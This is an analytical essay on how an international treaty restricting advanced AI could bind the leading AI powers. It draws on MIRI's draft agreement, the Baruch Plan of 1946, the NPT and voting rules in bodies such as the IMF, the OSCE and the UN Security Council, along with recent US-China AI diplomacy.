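# Treaty designs for holding the leading AI powers to their own rules

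## What such a treaty must do, and how powerful states escape their own rules

An AI security treaty would be an agreement between states to restrict the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence, but none exists. The closest agreement in international law is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its third article lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Interest in a stronger treaty comes largely from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many researchers fear that its builders could lose control of it, or that it would give overwhelming power to whoever had it first.

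The states that such a treaty most needs to restrain would also write most of it. These are the leading AI powers, currently the United States and China, whose companies and chips set the pace of AI. When great powers have written security treaties, they have usually kept a way out for themselves, such as a veto (one member's right to block a decision alone) or lighter duties. Drafters need to write rules that still hold when one of the strongest states breaks them.

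### What the treaty would regulate

The detailed drafts come from researchers outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would ban the development of superintelligence and then bring in other states. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed in January 2026 that states develop the most advanced AI together in a joint international project. A third text, from late 2025, is an agreement among middle powers, meaning states with economic weight but no lead in AI, without the leading AI powers.

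MIRI's draft specifies in detail what it would control, starting with large training runs. Training makes a blank model capable by adjusting billions of internal numbers over a vast body of data. Engineers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used, and more FLOP generally yields a more capable model. A treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, a limit on training stated in FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* gives three: monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP, a ban on post-training (the further training of an existing model) above 10²³, and a ban on all training above 10²⁴, except specialised runs that the treaty's technical body approves. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The limit on all training would therefore be less than a tenth of the compute that frontier developers, the companies or state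 projects that train the most capable models, were using when MIRI wrote the draft. The ban would stop their main line of work, which gives their governments a strong reason to want an exemption.

Nobody can count FLOP from outside a building, so the draft also controls chips. AI chips are physical objects, and their supply depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Under MIRI's terms, states would move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. This limit fits the training ban fairly well, because an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would pass the lower threshold of 10²² in under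 three weeks, though, so inspectors would depend a good deal on the owner to declare a run of that size.

MIRI's proposal also covers research, because better algorithms weaken the other two limits. If somebody finds a method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic, a run of 10²³ FLOP produces what used to take 10²⁴, so the threshold becomes ten times weaker even if everyone obeys it. MIRI would restrict work on much more efficient training methods, on training spread over many separate sites and on more efficient AI chips. These restrictions are probably the hardest part to check, since such research needs no special building and its results can be shared as text.

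### Why two states matter most

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The research group Epoch AI, in a catalogue of AI supercomputers as of March 2025, put about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The shares will have changed since, so both counts are only a rough guide. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China have about nine tenths of the catalogued capacity between them, so a treaty that bound neither would cover only about one tenth.

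The United States and China are in different positions, because China's access to the best chips depends partly on American licences. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that he thought China's own chip industry was probably many years behind, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an obvious interest in that estimate, but if it is roughly right, equal limits would affect the two sides differently. Beijing could see a freeze on training as a way to lock in an American lead, while Washington could suspect that China would use the pause to build up its chip industry. Each would then have a reason to want clauses that bind the other and to soften those that bind itself.

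### A treaty binds only the states that consent to it

Articles 34 to 38 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set the basic rules for non-parties, the states that have not consented to be bound by a treaty. The Convention calls them third states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-party is bound by an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise. Article 37 limits how the parties can later take back or change what a non-party has accepted.

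Article 38 leaves open one other way to bind states outside a treaty. A treaty rule can become customary international law, which binds states generally once enough of them follow the rule out of a sense of legal duty. This tends to be slow, and on the usual view a state that persistently objects while the custom is forming is not bound by it. A leading AI power that refused to sign would presumably also object.

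If 190 states ratified a ban on large training runs and the United States did not, a data centre in Texas could continue them without breaching the treaty. The parties could still try to make staying out costly by refusing to sell to the United States or cutting it off from their markets, as far as their other commitments allowed. The United Nations Security Council is a partial exception to the need for consent, because its decisions can bind every UN member. But members accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN, and the United States and China both hold a veto.

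The need for consent also explains why exemptions exist. A state can demand special terms for joining, such as a veto, if the treaty would be pointless without its participation. Small states such as Luxembourg lack this leverage.

### Where an exemption enters the text

There are five main places to look:

1. The obligations themselves. A treaty can ask less of some members than of others, by naming them or by choosing a cut-off date that happens to fit them.
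2. The vote. One member may have a veto, or its share of the votes may be large enough to do the same job. If a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, a member with 20 per cent can block it, though the word "veto" appears nowhere in the text.
3. Inspections. A member may be able to refuse a visit, delay it, or confine inspectors to the sites it has chosen to declare.
4. Penalties. A treaty body can find a member in breach and then discover that the next step needs that member's assent.
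5. The exit. Where a state can leave on a few months' notice, every other clause holds only for as long as the state finds it convenient.

The UN Security Council shows how voting and amendment rules can work together to protect powerful states. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. To keep states from judging their own cases, the drafters required a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement. But they imposed no such duty for votes on sanctions or force, where a permanent member had the most to lose by abstaining. Each permanent member can also block changes to these rules, because under Article 108 no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five have ratified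 it.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels against the government of Nicaragua and by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. If the losing state ignores a judgment of the Court, the winner can turn to the Security Council, as Nicaragua did that October. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, and the United States vetoed it. No state has a veto at the Court, but the United States could still block enforcement of the ruling in the Council. A drafter who removes the veto from one stage of a treaty therefore has to check whether the next stage refers the matter to a body where a powerful state still has one.

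The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) puts its exemption into the obligations, which differ for two classes of state. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. They may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection to prove it. Each of the five can also block any change to this exemption, because an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that has joined.

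An unequal treaty can still do a great deal of good. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and the founders of the UN were determined to avoid a repeat. By his own account, the American senator Tom Connally told delegates from smaller states at the 1945 San Francisco conference that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his copy as he spoke. Nearly every state in the world is a party to the NPT, despite its inequality, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons today than many officials in the early 1960s expected.

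How far the NPT's bargain applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear arsenals, which made sense if the main worry was nuclear weapons spreading to twenty or thirty states. A similar bargain might work for AI if the worry is that terrorists or small states will get hold of dangerous models. But the leading powers' developers are the most likely to build superintelligence, so a treaty that exempted those powers would leave out most of the danger it was meant to address.

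### Two questions to ask of every design

Two questions help sort the designs. Can the strongest party stop a clause from being used against it? What is left of the treaty if that party never joins?

The first concerns whether a superpower would have to break the treaty to get its way or could use the treaty's own procedures instead. Drafting matters here even though no text can physically prevent a superpower from breaking its word. An open breach gives the other parties warning and a legal ground to respond, but a state that uses a veto to keep a rule from ever being applied can leave them with neither.

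The second question is whether the treaty can work without one particular state. The NPT kept binding its other parties even though France and China stayed outside until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. An AI treaty that lost the United States would lose most of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue, and its remaining force would depend on whether the other states held something the Americans needed, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

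Getting leading powers to join a treaty tends to conflict with holding them to its rules. A leading power has a reason to stay out if it cannot block a clause, and the clauses that persuade it to join may appeal to it because it can block them. The governing council that MIRI proposes would at first have only the United States and China as members and would act by unanimity, so either could block a decision. This design gives much more weight to getting both signatures.

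### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments talk about AI, but so far they have agreed on very little beyond a way to warn each other. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an American statement about SI is often about ordinary AI.

China and the US held a first dialogue on AI during the September 2026 round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before his summit with President Xi Jinping later that month, President Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Even so, the summit led both governments to announce a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on risks and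 benefits, with a session due in November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Still, the channel resembles an early step on the path that MIRI sketches towards a treaty, in which secure lines between senior officials come well before any limits. On that path the two states would also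 disclose what their most consequential systems can do and notify each other before major training runs, but they have announced neither measure.

In November the United States sent China mixed signals on AI. On the 10th Bessent promised an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the 16th the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said afterwards that they agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI but had not gone into what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports the chip limits.

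On international control of AI, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Xi had already asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. But a general call for shared rules is easy to make when no inspections are attached, and China's own account of the Shenzhen talks described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's calls therefore don't show that China is ready for a treaty or that the United States is the obstacle.

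The most concrete result concerns weapons. On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is his account of a conversation, and its scope varies. Reuters quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then on "major military actions". Most of what an army does with AI could fall under the first phrase but not the second. The agreement goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

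Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' talks but mention no separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November meeting took place. The two presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Florida, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

A joint declaration from Shenzhen on 19 November also bears on the prospects of a treaty, though it does not mention AI. In it, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia called state consent and the immunity of state officials matters "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) took it as proof that the three men agree on little except that none of them should answer to courts, treaty limits or countries without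 a veto. That is a columnist's reading, and the passage is mainly about a criminal court that wants Putin arrested. Even so, both leading AI powers have now endorsed a principle that a treaty's drafter would have to get around. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

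## The 1946 plan to control atomic energy without a veto

In 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under a treaty whose violators could not use a veto to escape punishment. Historians call the offer the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. It never became a treaty, but it combined most of the measures people now propose for AI: international ownership of the dangerous work, inspectors with free access, penalties fixed in advance, and a timetable for the leading power to give up its lead.

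### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, drafted much of their report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) was finished within two months and set out what became the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

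Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy need the same materials and plants until a late stage, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge what its owner intended. AI presents a similar difficulty. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous plants itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, make all the nuclear fuel that could go into a bomb, and do its own research on explosives. States could still do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under licence.

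The Authority's ownership makes inspection easier. If only the Authority may lawfully run such a plant, any national plant is a breach, and nobody has to prove what it is for. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the speech that presented the American proposal to the UN, called the existence of such a national plant "an unambiguous danger signal". Some modern proposals for a joint AI project use the same reasoning.

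The Acheson–Lilienthal plan contained no punishments. The Authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. Beyond that, the consultants relied on early warning. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, they estimated that a state would need about a year after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to matter. The other members could use that year to respond, if necessary by conventional war.

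The plan had a technical weakness. To separate safe work from dangerous work, the consultants relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode. Other scientists objected almost at once, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode can teach about AI, note that later experience has not supported the idea. Baruch at least wanted the treaty to provide for constant re-examination of the line between safe and dangerous work. A compute threshold for AI draws a similar line, and better algorithms can change where it should be drawn.

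### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he thought a warning system gave too little security. Wu reports that when Baruch met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, they unanimously opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Truman sided with Baruch.

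In his speech of 14 June, Baruch told the commission: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He listed five violations that should carry penalties:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
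- running a dangerous project without a licence

He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Security Council could easily spend those months arguing. Present-day proposals for automatic penalties share his aim.

The legal mechanism was more modest than the speech. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko (1946), sent Moscow the text that Baruch proposed on 5 December in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Under Baruch's text, the Authority would report serious violations to the parties and to the Security Council, and the permanent members would agree not to use their veto to shield a violator. This avoided the need for an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member could have blocked. But because the veto remained in the Charter,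 a permanent member that had broken its promise about bombs could presumably also have used its veto, and the Council would still have had to count its vote.

A year earlier the United States had insisted on the veto because it would not let other states send American forces into action without its consent. Wu attributes the change to the destructive power of the bomb and to a growing belief in Washington that the most likely violator was the Soviet Union or one of its allies. The new rule formally bound the United States as well, but Washington had little to fear from a vote in 1946, and the order of the plan's steps also protected it.

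### Who would give up what, and when

The American plan put control before disarmament. The Authority would begin with raw materials, then take over the production plants, and deal with explosives last. The United States would release its knowledge in matching stages. Acheson's committee, in its letter introducing the work of Barnard and colleagues, expressly refused to say when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said that it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, once the treaty had fixed the punishments and an adequate system of control was working, but he never defined "adequate".

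One of the Authority's first tasks would have been a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while American factories kept producing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away partway through after learning a good deal and giving up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

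The Americans had a serious reason for this order. They had sent most of their army home while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe, so giving up the bomb at once would have left them the weaker side. In July Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Almost nobody knew how few bombs the United States had. At the end of 1946 it had about seven, while its own war planners were assuming 196.

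Gromyko reversed the order, putting disarmament before control. On 19 June he proposed a convention under which states would renounce atomic weapons, stop making them and destroy all existing stocks within three months. Only the United States had any. A system of control would follow after a committee had studied it, and the Security Council veto would stay. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, a point Gromyko repeated in July, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past. Domestic punishment is a weak remedy when the likely violator is the government itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko with a history of failed weapons bans, starting with the ban on poisoning wells.

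Each side was asking the other to take an irreversible step. The commission's majority suggested that the commission itself decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. That could hardly reassure the Soviet Union, which had only one ally among the other eleven members.

### Ten votes to none

On 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, New York, the commission voted to adopt a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

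No state had a veto in the commission, but the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have one. The Council sent the matter back in March 1947. The commission wrote a second report that year and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

The commission's members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Moscow could therefore tell fairly accurately from the commission's votes how the Council would divide without a veto.

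Ten states, including four of the Security Council's five permanent members, had agreed on the main principles of a control treaty, but no treaty came into force. Baruch's December text made this almost inevitable, because the system would start only after every state whose participation was necessary for its success had ratified. This condition was sensible for bombs, since states that disarmed while the Soviet Union kept developing them would have been less safe than before. But it also let the Soviet Union block the whole treaty by staying out, which was a greater power than the veto Baruch wanted it to give up.

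### Why the plan failed

Baruch's insistence on punishment certainly did harm. In mid-December only Australia and Brazil supported his demand for an immediate vote, and Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had made it known that they disliked American inflexibility, according to TIME. By then the Soviet position had moved a little. On the day of the vote Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major difference. Wu, following the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks the Americans missed a chance to find out what Gromyko's phrase meant.

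The later negotiations suggest that Kihss was too hopeful. Baruch resigned soon after the vote, and the talks went on for almost three years without success. The majority kept to the report he had pushed through, so the failure of the talks after he left is not conclusive evidence against Kihss. But the twelve amendments that the Soviet Union proposed in 1947 went well beyond the veto. They reopened whether the ban on weapons should come before control, whether there should be one treaty or several, and whether the Authority could do research on weapons.

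Inspection was a deeper obstacle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's personal files to show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But when the Soviet delegates had to give details, they offered periodic visits to declared plants, refused to have inspectors stationed in the country and said almost nothing about secret sites. They had reason to fear inspection as well as to evade it, because inspectors would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without looking to Moscow like a mortal threat.

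The friendly majority explains why the Soviet Union would not give up the veto in particular. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, expected any international authority to be American in reality. Washington's allies showed some independence when they quarreled with Baruch in mid-December, but they disagreed with him mainly about timing and tone, and within two weeks all of them had voted for his report.

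The American monopoly probably explains the most, because it gave both governments a reason to prefer no deal. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted if it insisted: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to catch up. With that much time, Washington had little reason to bargain. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 and had no wish to freeze it while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. He said this forty years later, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

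Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. They add that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. If Baruch had dropped the clause on punishment, the talks would probably have been friendlier but ended the same way.

### The objection that punishing a great power means war

Several Americans had a different objection, that the clause was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if the control system broke down, so would cooperation in the UN, and a veto would then make little difference. A small state might submit to penalties voted by the Council, but the Soviet Union would submit only to force, and a vote of ten to one would not make a war against it any easier to fight. TIME observed that a government immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment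 too. Baruch knew this and accepted that the ultimate penalty might be war.

Wallace went further and claimed that once a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. But the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and building a bomb is not obviously an armed attack. To close this gap, the American delegation suggested in a memorandum of July 1946 that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one. So the voting rule did affect whether a response would be lawful, even if it could not make the response easy.

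The best reply to the objection is that removing the veto at least puts the violator formally in the wrong. Baruch wanted violations "stigmatized as international crimes". Without a veto, a government deciding whether to join in sanctions would have an official decision to rely on, rather than only one bloc's accusation and another's denial.

The reply is sound, but it supports less than Baruch asked for. A formal finding of breach is enough to put a state in the wrong, and a majority could make that finding while the permanent members kept their veto over the use of force. Gromyko's remark about majority decisions in inspection bodies left some room for this arrangement, but nobody established whether the Soviet Union would have let a majority declare it in breach.

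The objection is somewhat weaker for AI, because even the leading AI powers depend on chips or chipmaking machines from abroad, and withholding them is a penalty well short of war.

### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe worked mostly from other historians' books, which cover the American side much better than the Soviet one, and they warn that this is a single case. One encouraging lesson they draw is that a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon officially adopted a plan to hand it over, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. They attribute this to widespread fear of the bomb and the sense after the war that ordinary politics had failed.

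Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the plan needed the support of hard-headed officials who put national power first, and who dropped it as soon as relations with Moscow worsened. Secrecy also distorted the debate. Groves controlled the information, so few people could challenge his forecast that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in four years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan, but they think very different circumstances might have. One was rough equality between the two powers in nuclear and conventional strength, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. The United States and China are closer to equality in AI than the two sides were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but the American lead in chips could still revive the dispute over who gives up what first.

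They also set out where the comparison is poor:

- States owned the atomic programmes, while private companies build most AI.
- Atomic energy had little economic use in 1946. AI is already spread through the economy, so handing the dangerous part to an authority would cost far more.
- Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and AI may give no such demonstration before governments have to act.
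- A nuclear test is easier to detect from outside than progress in AI.
- More bombs add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, which makes cheating more tempting.

Most of these differences make an AI treaty harder. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that relations between today's great powers were less zero-sum than in 1946, which would help. The United States has tightened its chip controls since then, which makes their view less certain.

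They also judged the nuclear supply chain easier to control than AI's. That now looks doubtful for the largest training runs, because so few companies make the chips, whereas many countries have low-grade uranium ore. But controlling supply can create false confidence. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the trust through which the United States and its allies bought uranium controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. The Soviet Union still found enough uranium for a bomb in under four years.

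## Choosing how the governing body votes

Baruch wanted to take the veto away from states that broke their promises, but a member without a formal veto can still block a decision if its vote is large enough, if the body by custom acts only when everyone agrees, or if it has enough influence over other voters. A drafter therefore has to test each voting rule against the hardest case, in which the accused is the United States or China.

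### The main rules

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member objects. Diplomats like consensus because it never forces a decision on anyone. But it gives every member a veto, so a state accused of a breach can block any decision against it.

Under a simple majority, a proposal needs more than half the votes cast. A two-thirds majority protects minorities better and, where each state has one vote, still gives no single state a veto. In a body of 150 states, 51 would have to object to block a proposal. Large states tend to dislike both rules, because the United States, with about 340 million people, would have the same vote as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand.

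A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can use one to tighten its limits. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, called an adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment takes effect without ratification six months after formal notice and binds every party, even those that voted against it. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule has served mainly as a threat that holdouts could be outvoted.

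An AI treaty could borrow this procedure to lower its compute thresholds as algorithms improve, but the groups would need to be chosen carefully. The Montreal groups each have dozens of members, so no single state can block a majority in its group. If an AI treaty put the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, in one group and all other states in the other, a majority of the first group would require both countries, so each would have a veto again.

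Weighted voting gives members unequal shares of the vote, based for example on financial contributions, population or computing power. It makes joining more attractive to large states but risks giving one of them a veto.

### When a large share becomes a veto

If one member holds a share *w* of the votes and a decision needs a quota *q*, that member can block it alone whenever 1 − *w*, the share held by everyone else, is below *q*. Under a two-thirds quota, a drafter who wants nobody to have a veto must keep every member's share to one third or less. Raising the quota lowers the share needed for a veto, so at 85 per cent a member needs only slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes.

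The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives its 191 members votes roughly in proportion to their financial contributions. Most decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 per cent. The United States can block these alone because it has 16.49 per cent of the votes, according to Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. Japan, China and Germany could also block them by acting together, with 17.53 per cent between them, but China, India, Russia and Brazil could not, because they have only 13.52 per cent.

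In the 1970s, as the American share of votes fell towards 20 per cent, the members of the International Monetary Fund raised the majority required for many important decisions from 80 to 85 per cent to preserve the American veto. Changing the Fund's articles also takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block any attempt to lower that threshold. A drafter who caps voting shares has to protect the cap in a similar way, by ensuring that no member can change it alone or block others from fixing it.

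A member can even block a decision by doing nothing. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in members' contributions (IMF 2023). The American governor must have been among them, since the others together hold too few votes to reach that figure. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of contributions have consented in writing (IMF 2025), and the US Congress has not approved it. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out, although the Treasury secretary supported it. Some Republicans thought the deal favoured China. In May the IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), a paper on giving members more time to consent. So if an AI treaty let a majority tighten a limit but made the change wait for national consents, a leading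 power could still block it by withholding consent.

Voting shares can also be a poor guide to influence. In the European Community's council of the 1950s, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Most majority decisions needed twelve votes. Every other member had an even number, so their votes could never add up to eleven and Luxembourg could never provide the twelfth.

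Researchers measure such effects with the Banzhaf index. It counts how often each member could change the result by switching its vote, across all possible combinations of yes and no votes, and divides that count by the total for all members. Petróczy found that, by this measure, the United States has 23.26 per cent of the power in the IMF under a simple majority, well above its share of the votes. Under the 85 per cent quota it has only 2.91 per cent, the same as Japan, China and Germany.

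The second figure seems to make the United States weakest where it has a veto. This is because most combinations of members that reach 85 per cent do so narrowly, so any one of several large members could sink the proposal. The index does not distinguish between these members, though only the United States could sink a proposal that everybody else supported. Simple subtraction is therefore the better test for a drafter worried about one powerful state. The index is more useful for routine decisions. Petróczy calculates that influence in the IMF would match voting shares most closely with a quota of 58 or 60 per cent, though at 58 per cent only about a quarter of the possible combinations would pass, compared with about half under a simple majority.

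How votes are allocated matters as much as the quota. If an AI treaty allocated them in proportion to computing power, the United States would have about 75 per cent, based on Epoch AI's figures for March 2025, enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. Guerreschi, in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, instead proposes an assembly without vetoes, in which votes would at first depend on population and GDP. If the two counted equally, the United States would have roughly 15 per cent and China 17 per cent. Neither could then block a two-thirds decision alone, though together they would come close. It is hard to see why the United States would accept 15 per cent of the votes while it leads in computing power, and Guerreschi's plan accordingly starts without the United States or China.

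### Taking the vote away from the accused

Another solution is to keep the voting shares as they are but bar a state from voting in its own case. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states, normally decides by consensus. In January 1992 its members adopted a rule, known as "consensus minus one", that lets them act without the consent of a state guilty of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations. They used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia.

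The rule allows only political steps outside the offender's territory, so the others cannot use it to send inspectors. It also fails if even one other member sides with the accused. Russia kept its seat after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 because a suspension would have required the consent of Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. China and the United States both have more allies than Yugoslavia had in 1992. Barring the accused from voting therefore works better under majority rule, because one ally cannot block the decision.

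Article 27(3) of the UN Charter similarly requires Security Council members to abstain from votes on settling their own disputes, but they have mostly ignored it. The last clear case of a state abstaining for this reason was in 1960, when Argentina complained that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its soil. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine, and Norway objected that it should have abstained. States avoid the duty partly by calling a quarrel a "situation", since the Charter neither defines a dispute nor names anyone to decide whether one exists. An AI treaty would need to say what event removes a member's vote. A formal complaint by a set number of other parties would be a clearer test than whether a "dispute" exists.

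### MIRI's council of two

The council that MIRI proposes could not bar an accused member from voting, because only the United States and China would sit on it at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft treaty. Article III requires the two countries to agree on all the council's "proactive" decisions and lets each veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. Under Article XI, the council can determine that a state has violated the agreement and then require it to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XI has no voting rule of its own and does not exclude the accused, so a finding of noncompliance presumably also needs both members' agreement.

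If China suspected an American company of a secret training run above the limit and filed a complaint, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy China, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection, but both the inspection and a finding of breach would need American consent. The United States could refuse both without violating the agreement, and China could do the same if the roles were reversed. Any other party could also complain, but it would have no vote.

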